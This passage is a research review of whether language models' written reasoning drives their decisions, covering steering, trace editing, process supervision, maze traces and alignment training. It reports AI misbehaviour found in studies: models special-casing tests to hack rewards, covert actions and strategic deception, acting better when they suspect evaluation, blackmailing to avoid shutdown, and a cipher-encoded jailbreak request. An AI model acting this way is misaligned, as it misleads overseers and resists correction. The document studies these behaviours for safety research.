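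Cox and colleagues describe two main ways the reasoning went wrong. In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the new answer. One steered model defended a sentence about Lionel Messi by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A steered model that was told limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand repeated this correctly, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

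A judging model classified a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering. It labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, and 40 as non-entailment. The hallucinated answers had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. This kind of broken reasoning made up more than half of the failures and became more common as the steering got stronger. Fewer than a quarter of the failures resembled the coherent rationalizations in the Baby Shark trace.

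In the non-entailment cases, the text still supported the old answer, so the researchers argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the text. They concede, however, that the vector also acted on the answer tokens, so it may simply have forced the model to write "No".

Cox and colleagues had little success with a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its early activations predicted the answer well only on the anachronism questions, and steering flipped hardly more answers than a random vector did. They suspect that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on the text. Esakkiraja's results show that steering can still change some decisions by reasoning models, though deciding whether to call a tool is a different task from judging a sentence.

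### How much of the effect runs through the text

The flip rates support a weaker claim than the title *Therefore I am. I Think*, which suggests that the decision comes first and the thinking afterwards. With thinking on, even the strongest steering left most decisions unchanged in four of the eight comparisons. Those decisions may have been too firm for steering to change, or they may have depended on something the vector did not affect.

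Turning off Qwen's thinking lowered the flip rate from steering on When2Call from 62% to 29% in one direction and from 49% to 18% in the other. These results are harder to reconcile with the title, because steering should work equally well without the reasoning if the reasoning only rationalized a decision already made.

A likely reason is that the researchers applied the vector to the prompt and to every token the model generated. When the model reasoned first, the vector acted on hundreds more tokens, and the model then continued from sentences the vector had already biased. Macar and colleagues described a similar process for hints, which slightly bias many small choices as the model writes. In the Baby Shark trace, the sentence that equates playing a song with setting the volume is an excuse, but it may also have helped cause the call.

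One way to test this is to steer only part of the run. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used vectors for emotions such as fear to shift models' choices under risk. In several tasks, steering only the thinking produced broadly the same pattern as steering both the thinking and the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered models' decisions about refusing requests and likewise found that activations and written reasoning each carried part of the effect. Esakkiraja's experiment therefore shows that a tendency present before the reasoning can influence the choice, but not that the choice was complete by then.

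### A decision that forms at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. As the previous section described, a probe could read this decision clearly only at the end of the reasoning.

A probe can detect an early decision when there is one. After the researchers fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, a probe at the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.997. The original model had little judgment to detect before it reasoned. With thinking switched off, it chose to speak in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent.

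Another probe was used to identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. It was right about 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end. The model apparently recognised the situation first and chose an action later. Some of the early signal in the tool experiments could likewise come from the model recognising whether a suitable tool exists. *Why2Speak* also found that mixing conversations from different sources made the decision look more readable in advance than it was, and Esakkiraja's BFCL set also mixes sources.

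The researchers also edited the text to check whether the reasoning influenced the decision. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 28% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40%. This suggests that the first half of the reasoning had a modest influence on the decision. The result may not hold for every kind of input, because the main probe tests used short reconstructed excerpts, and a weak early signal did appear on full conversations.

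### Which text edits would undo an early tendency

Cox and colleagues also edited the text without any steering. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with "..." or with a version that GPT-5 had altered slightly to imply the opposite answer. The altered version stopped before stating the conclusion, so the model had no final line to copy. The table gives the range over the five models.

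| Questions | AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed by deletion | Answers changed by contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Deleting the reasoning usually did not change the answer. This is consistent with the model deciding early, but the model could also have worked out the answer after the deletion. That may have happened on the logic questions, where the early signal was weak. In either case, an overseer who only removes suspect reasons should expect little change, much as removing statements of self-preservation barely affected blackmail.

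Contrary reasoning could overturn a tendency even when a probe could read it almost perfectly in advance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on anachronisms, deleting the reasoning changed 6% of answers, while contrary reasoning changed 78%. Contrary reasoning had much less effect on the social questions, where the early signal was equally clear. How easily a probe can read a tendency is evidently a poor guide to how easily contrary reasoning can overturn it.

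Changing a stated conclusion can also change a model's decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that a navigation model's decisions changed when researchers replaced its reasoning, and changed to a similar degree when they edited only the directions in it, such as "turn left" to "turn right". The paper presents this as evidence that the model follows the conclusion rather than merely copying words, but copying would produce the same result.

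Inserting an objection into the reasoning may not change the decision if the model can explain it away. The steered Baby Shark trace already contained the statement that the request had nothing to do with volume, so inserting that point again might have little effect while the steering vector was still applied. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not try such edits.

Jo's example shows what an edit might need to contain. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled runs, depending on the instructions, even with up to 4,096 tokens to think and answer. In one trace, the model weighed the weather and the effort of walking but only briefly mentioned where the car was. Improving the passage about the weather would probably leave the advice unchanged. A sentence pointing out that the car has to be at the car wash would supply the missing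 step, though Jo did not test this. The model sometimes reaches the right answer without an edit. In five of the six correct runs whose activations could be read, the activations still leaned towards "walk" just before the model gave its recommendation.

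## Grading correct steps and training on wrong ones in mathematics and mazes

Training a model on reasoning steps could change how it handles every later problem, while an edit to its reasoning in a single run affects only that run. Mathematics and mazes are useful for studying this because people or programs can check each step as well as the answer. Researchers have tried rewarding correct steps, and have also trained models on steps unrelated to the problem.

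### Similar answers with fewer faulty steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school word problems in GSM8K. For outcome supervision, they had the model generate many solutions to each problem, then trained it on those with the right answer, whatever their steps. For process supervision, they trained it to reproduce solutions written by people.

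The researchers counted wrong final answers, then had people look for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. The last two rows of the table add a grader, a second model that scores solutions. The researchers used its scores to guide further training and to help choose the final answer.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
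| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then RL with an outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then RL with a step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a grader, process supervision cut the rate of faulty steps by over 40% but barely changed the rate of wrong answers. The step figures are noisy: one of them, 19.8%, could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one or both raters had to object. The outcome grader did as well as the step grader, although its training data recorded only whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed with human labels of the steps more often than with the labels it had trained on.

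The split suggests that training can improve a model's written reasoning a good deal without making its decisions more accurate. For example, in one of the faulty solutions, the model has to work out how many masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It makes the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplies 6 by 2 and correctly answers 12. Training on human solutions might correct such a statement without changing the calculation.

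The experiment can't confirm this, because two models with similar error rates may solve different problems or use different methods. Uesato and colleagues did not edit the steps to see whether the answers changed, and they caution that the written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

### A grader that chose among finished solutions

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and with much more feedback. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers used the labels to train a step grader that estimates the probability $p_k$ that step $k$ is correct. A solution's score is the product over all its steps:

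$$\text{score} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

Five steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.95. If one of them drops to 0.20, the score falls to 0.19.

A separate model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step grader picked the one it scored highest. Lightman and colleagues report that its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome grader and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two graders were trained on different data, but the step grader also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

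Lightman and colleagues used the same generator in every case and chose not to train it by reinforcement learning, so its way of solving problems could not have changed. Their result shows that checking steps is a good way to pick a correct solution from many candidates. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless describes the method as one that "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. That would require training the generator on the grader's scores, which the paper left for future work.

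### Step rewards in actual training

Some researchers who tried grading individual reasoning steps gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek's developers dropped step graders early in their work on R1. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and they concluded that a model would inevitably learn to exploit the grader. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports no benefit from language-model judges, rule-based checks of intermediate values or several ways of dividing the text into steps.

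Other work in mathematics has had more success with rubrics, which are checklists written for each problem. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, began with a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. Its solutions sometimes jumped to the correct result with no valid derivation, which the researchers call a miracle step. They made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where the solution was flawed in other ways but still reached the correct answer. The model may have remembered some of these answers from its pretraining data.

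Rewarding whole solutions according to a rubric reduced miracle steps by 71%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model found at least one sound solution to 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 26.7%. The change goes beyond wording, since a valid derivation is hard to fake even for a model that knows the answer. But the model could still take its answer from memory and write a sound derivation alongside it.

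A reward for the whole solution also credits its bad steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. Their method therefore gives each step its own reward. For a token $t$ in step $k$, the training signal is roughly

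$$A_t = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + d_k$$

where $r$ is the reward for the final answer and the required format, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over several attempts at the same problem, and $d_k$ is how well step $k$ meets the rubric compared with the same step in the other attempts. A positive signal makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

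Rewarding individual steps, rather than giving each solution one rubric score, raised the share of AIME 2025 attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps from 34.5% to 46.7%. Xie and colleagues call this share the faithful reasoning rate, but it measures correctness, not whether the text reveals where the answer came from. Accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems also rose by 3.57 points.

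Models did learn to exploit some of these rewards. In Xie's study, 48.1% of AIME attempts fell into loops of rewriting and rechecking when each solution received a single rubric score, because the rubric gave credit for visible effort. Step rewards cut this to 26.5%. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded sentences that were supported by a source text, and the model began to write correct sentences that added nothing. Such rewards improve the reasoning by the grader's standard, but the extra text doesn't help solve the problem.

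### Whether the better steps are used

Correct steps and correct answers can improve together without the answers coming from the steps. At Stanford, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence directly, with a relative of Lanham's early-answering test. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

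$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the answer was about as likely from the start as at the end.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The answer's dependence on the reasoning trace fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On puzzles where the traces at the end of training neither mattered to the answer nor informed an outside reader, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

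Yu and colleagues then took eight of the puzzles with the lowest dependence and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, leaving out the final answers. With 64 traces per puzzle, dependence after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces, and accuracy rose too. Adding the dependence score to the reward also raised dependence, without lowering accuracy.

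These results are better evidence of a changed decision process than a count of correct steps, because they show that the answer becomes likely only as the model writes. But in the reward version, a model could earn a high score by getting worse at answering from a partial trace, even if it had already worked out the answer from the prompt alone.

### A search trace with the wrong maze

The opposite experiment trains a model on bad reasoning and checks whether its answers get worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every line of a trace. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of language or mazes.

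The traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ estimates the number still needed. Here $h$ is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

One example maze is a corridor of four cells numbered 0 to 3, with the start at cell 1 and the goal at cell 3. In the format the models learned, "create" adds a cell to the open list and "close" explores it. The two numbers after each word are the cell's coordinates, and the numbers marked "c" are $g$ and $h$.

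```
create 1 0 c0 c2
close  1 0 c0 c2
create 0 0 c1 c3
create 2 0 c1 c1
close  2 0 c1 c1
create 3 0 c2 c0
close  3 0 c2 c0
```

After exploring the start, A* can explore either cell 0, with $f = 1 + 3 = 4$, or cell 2, with $f = 1 + 1 = 2$. It explores cell 2 and reaches the goal from there. The answer is the path 1, 2, 3.

For the swapped training set, Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze and its correct path but inserted the trace from another maze. In the corridor example, the trace might start by exploring a cell that doesn't exist, but the answer would still be 1, 2, 3. They trained each model on 500,000 examples and tested it on five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, caves have open chambers, and the fifth kind has randomly placed walls. The table shows how often the model's path was legal and reached the goal.

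| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

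When trained on Wilson mazes, models given swapped traces did about as well as models given correct ones on the three kinds of maze without loops, and better on caves. When trained on random-wall mazes, models given swapped traces did better on every kind of maze, with the largest gains on caves and random walls. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

Models trained on correct traces also sometimes reached the goal after an invalid trace. This happened in 2–8% of the Wilson model's correct answers and 7–19% of the random-walls model's. In a separate test, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the figure was 38–48%. One wrong operation among hundreds makes a whole trace invalid, so some of these traces may have been nearly right. Conversely, in 8% of the Wilson model's responses, the search was valid but the path didn't match it.

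Reinforcement learning on the final path raised the random-walls model's accuracy on random-walls mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson model's traces stayed valid, so this training doesn't always make traces worse.

### Unneeded content and unneeded tokens

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a trace doesn't come from the meaning a reader would find in it. Accuracy fell when they mixed correct and swapped traces in various proportions, then recovered when all the traces were swapped. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. Accuracy may also have fallen because a mixture gives the model fewer examples of each kind to learn from.

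The Wilson model solved 83% of its mazes with swapped traces but only 10% with no traces, so the irrelevant text was evidently useful in some way.

Writing a trace, even one from the wrong maze, might give the model extra passes to work on the maze in its activations. Lanham's chat model gained nothing from rows of dots, but nobody had trained it to use them. Alternatively, the benefit might come from learning to predict the traces during training. A trace from the wrong maze still shows which cells are neighbours and how to measure distance, so predicting it could teach the model about grids in general. Making the swapped-trace model answer without writing a trace would help distinguish these explanations. If its accuracy did not fall, the model would have needed the traces only during training.

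*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and the state they carry need not match what the words mean in English. A trace that looks wrong to a reader could therefore still hold information the model uses. But the swapped training traces held no information about the mazes they accompanied, so the model could not have learned a hidden code for the mazes from them.

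### The case against calling it thinking

The same group at Arizona State University draws wider conclusions in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thoughts" because the names encourage people to trust wrong answers. They cite their own experiment, in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct.

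They suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. If $T$ is the task and $PA$ the added text, a useful addition is one for which

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

This condition doesn't require $PA$ to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues present the idea as speculative. They claim that users can't rely on traces having a readable meaning, but they don't say that traces never have one. They exempt research into how the tokens help the model.

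Their claim that no internal state changes when a model produces "aha", except that its context is one token longer, seems too strong. Processing that token produces new activations, and in one of R1's traces a probe's prediction of the answer changed at about the point where the decisive fact appeared in the text.

They recommend checking solutions instead of reading traces, and doubt that overseers should use traces for safety monitoring. A program can check a path through a maze, but not whether a model was right to reject a job applicant. The bias behind such a decision may be visible only across many cases.

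### From small models to large ones

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model. They wrote the A* traces in structured English and fine-tuned the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
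| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper calls the results largely consistent with those from the small models, since training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model's accuracy of about 1% on Wilson mazes. Training on answers alone also did this, so the improvement can't be attributed to the traces. Swapped traces gave essentially no benefit over answers alone and did much worse on caves. Correct traces gained 21 points on depth-first mazes, where every solved maze also had a valid trace. The content of the traces therefore mattered for this model on at least one kind of maze, though correct traces also did worse than answers alone on caves.

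Other experiments with pretrained models support the group's view. Kambhampati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, pairing correct answers with either correct or incorrect traces. The models trained on incorrect traces performed better. The researchers also cite another team's finding that a smaller model improved at mathematics and coding after training on traces full of wrong calculations.

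These experiments show that a model can learn to answer well alongside wrong or irrelevant text, but not that models trained in the usual way ignore what they write. In the swapped set, the trace never helps to predict the path, so training doesn't reward using its content and somewhat favours ignoring it. When the trace does contain steps towards the answer, training can teach the model to use them. This would be consistent with the finding that planted errors and paraphrases make some reasoning models' answers worse.

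Task difficulty also matters. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all Wilson mazes without a trace, so a trace could add little. On a problem the model can't solve without written reasoning, a swapped trace would supply none of the missing steps, and we would expect its content to matter much more. Training a large reasoning model on swapped natural-language traces for such problems would be a fairer test of the claim. Maze traces also can't show whether a model would adopt motives expressed in its trace, because they contain only moves and distances.

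## Training on reasoning that expresses different motives

Maze traces contain no motives, but the reasoning a model writes while programming can express one, such as solving the problem or only passing the tests. In 2025, researchers trained a model on reasoning that often focused on the tests. They made sure that every program in the training data was an honest solution, but the model cheated more after training.

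### Honest programs, suspicious reasoning

The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to special-case, which means writing code that checks for a particular input and returns whatever output the test expects. The team counted any special-casing as a hack.

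To produce the training data, the team told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model then hacked 28% of the time, according to a judging model. The team sampled ten attempts per problem to find honest ones, filtered out the hacks, and checked the rest by hand, catching two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

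They fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways, then tested it on new problems of exactly the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the prompt, the model hacked less than before training, as one would expect from training on honest programs. When they removed the instruction, so that the model learned to write the same reasoning and programs in response to an ordinary request, it hacked significantly more than before training.

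Let $x$ be the ordinary request, $h$ the added instruction, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the program. The training data and the training goal were

$$(c, y) \sim p(c, y \mid x, h)\ \text{ with } y \text{ honest}, \qquad \text{raise } \log p(c, y \mid x)$$

The filter looked only at $y$, so whatever the instruction had done to $c$ stayed in the data.

Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and one test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. In its trace, the model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to work around it, and decided to write the correct logic first. Most traces were milder than this one. The team published ten traces chosen at random and rated seven of them innocent.

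Training on honest examples with the instruction removed produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction kept. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because training a model to hack when told to does less to make it hack when not told to. The team tested only this kind of coding problem and a multiple-choice version of it, and doubts that the same mechanism explains why leading models hack today.

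### Why honest examples could teach cheating

Models tend to act in line with what they have just written. If training makes a model think about the tests more often, it may hack more often, even though every example ended honestly. Let $T$ stand for reasoning that dwells on the tests. Then

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(T)\,P(\text{hack} \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(\text{hack} \mid \text{not } T)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's reasoning focuses on the tests 20% of the time, and that the model hacks in 50% of those cases and 5% of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is 14%. Training on honest programs lowers the two hacking rates to 35% and 2%, but the reasoning now focuses on the tests 60% of the time, so the overall rate rises to about 22%. If the reasoning had focused on the tests 90% of the time both before and after training, the same drops in the two hacking rates would have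 lowered the overall rate from about 46% to 32%.

The team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples with the instruction removed. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot before this training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

A different explanation is that the examples carry hidden traces of the model that produced them. In subliminal learning, researchers tell a model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Hidden traces alone should have little influence on models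 built on a different base, but the examples did influence such models, so the readable content probably matters. The examples' influence was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, so hidden traces may have added to it there.

The prompt also matters in its own right. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, across four behaviours and two models, a trained behaviour spread less widely the further the training prompt was from the model's default persona. An instruction to pass the tests at any cost is unusual, so behaviour learned under it may not carry over to other prompts. If the instruction is removed, the model learns the same behaviour as part of how it ordinarily acts.

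The experiment lacks the most useful control, training on the honest programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. Another good check would be to rewrite the traces to remove all talk of tests. The team agreed that both would be valuable.

A simpler experiment varied only the reasoning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions.

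| Training examples | Non-mathematical answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| A neutral sentence before each solution | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" before each solution | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no training on the box itself | 97.4% |

The last row supports the consistency explanation, because the model learned to write the policy and then followed it, boxing its answers without any training on the boxes. The researchers don't know why the neutral sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, produced well over half of the effect. Other neutral sentences had less effect, down to 21.5%. Some of what looks like learning from a stated reason may therefore come from adding almost any fixed text.

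A model's answer can also be inconsistent with its reasoning. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that models trained to write corrupted reasoning often answered correctly despite it. Even the reward-hacking data contains a trace in which the model plans to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then writes a correct program. Training on an example like that rewards the model for not following its reasoning.

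### Learning to reason from written rules

Developers use the same trick of removing part of the prompt to teach good motives. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models to follow safety rules:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt, along with a request that might break them, and have the model write its reasoning and a response.
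3. Filter the results with a grading model that can also see the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the rules.

In the notation above, $h$ is now a set of rules rather than an invitation to cheat. OpenAI trains on the reasoning as well as the response, while most earlier methods used written rules only to decide which responses were good.

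In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a website, so that the police can't find its owner. The user encodes the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it, recognises the trick, recalls that its policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting such tricks and at answering harmless requests. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about rules.

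### Covert actions and the awareness of being tested

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried the method on motives more directly. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on a short set of rules. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and disallow excuses such as serving a greater good.

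Different researchers built the tests separately from the training tasks. The 26 evaluations included more than 180 environments. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In new environments, the trained models quoted the rules in their reasoning and applied them. A few serious failures remained.

The models also became more aware that they were being tested, which by itself makes them behave better. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. OpenAI notes that this awareness also rose during reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming.

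OpenAI doesn't say how much of the drop awareness explains, but the published rates allow a rough limit. Since awareness lowers the rate of covert actions, o3's rate when it did not suspect a test must have been at least 13% before training. Suppose training changed nothing except how often o3 suspected a test. If $u$ is the share of cases in which the trained model suspects nothing, then

$$0.13\,u \le 0.004, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u \le 0.03$$

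The trained model would have to suspect a test at least 97% of the time and hardly ever act covertly when it did. If it suspected a test only half the time, its rate of covert action in the other half could be at most 0.8%, still far below 13%. This limit is not conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and editing the text can only change suspicions that appear in it.

Deception fell less on prompts that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for instance, falsely claim to have fixed code. The rate there dropped from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. But if awareness accounted for part of the drop elsewhere, we would expect a smaller effect on realistic prompts.

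### Reasons and examples in *Teaching Claude Why*

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes in fictional tests. Most of their comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which did one of these things 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained Claude on cases that closely resembled the tests. Each case gave Claude a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and they kept only the responses in which Claude declined. Training on these responses helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt and removed the instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The most effective instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final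 decisions to people. Claude declined in both sets of responses, but it explained its ethical reasons more fully in the new set.

In another set, a user faced the dilemma, and Claude had no such temptations. The user asked for advice, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
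|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, Claude declines (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Cases like the test, Claude declines and explains its ethics (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same kind of data (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The final rewrite, in which Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and revised its answer to fit, made nearly all the difference to the advice data. The researchers had switched extended thinking off in all these datasets, so by "reasoning" they mean the explanation that the user sees, not hidden reasoning.

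The rewrite may also have changed the advice itself, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the reasons alone. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate the two in a small model trained to show concern for animals. In the training texts, they kept the recommendations but replaced the ethical reasons about animals with practical ones. The model then expressed less concern for animals on new prompts than models whose training texts kept the ethical reasons.

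Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through documents and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe the characters' decisions and inner states, and none is about blackmail. In one comparison, training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning on harmlessness added to this benefit.

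Models trained on cases like the test behaved well on the test but less well elsewhere. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice misbehaved less overall than models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. But their 85-million-token set also contained ethical explanations, so the advice data may have done better partly because its situations were more varied or less like a test.

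One pair of examples shows how the model's written reasoning changed. Before training, a model facing shutdown called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and went ahead with it, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. After training on advice to users, it listed blackmail among five options, rejected it as coercive and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. The training data contained only such advice, so the model had not simply memorised this reply.

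In both this trace and those from the reward-hacking experiment, the model considers a bad action and then doesn't take it. In the reward-hacking data, the model often dropped the hack without stating an objection, whereas the trained Claude gave reasons that would apply in many other situations. This difference could explain why considering misconduct went along with more cheating in the reward-hacking experiment and less misbehaviour in the other, although neither experiment tested this.

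### How far the good behaviour extends

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5.

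The two accounts don't really contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues found several kinds of training that generalised well and at least one that did not, and they warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack in training environments that reward hacking. A developer who picks the best of many datasets by its effect on a few tests may also get a more favourable impression than a team that investigates failures after release.

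Standard tests can miss some failures. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed such code with ordinary helpful conversations, which seemed to fix the problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

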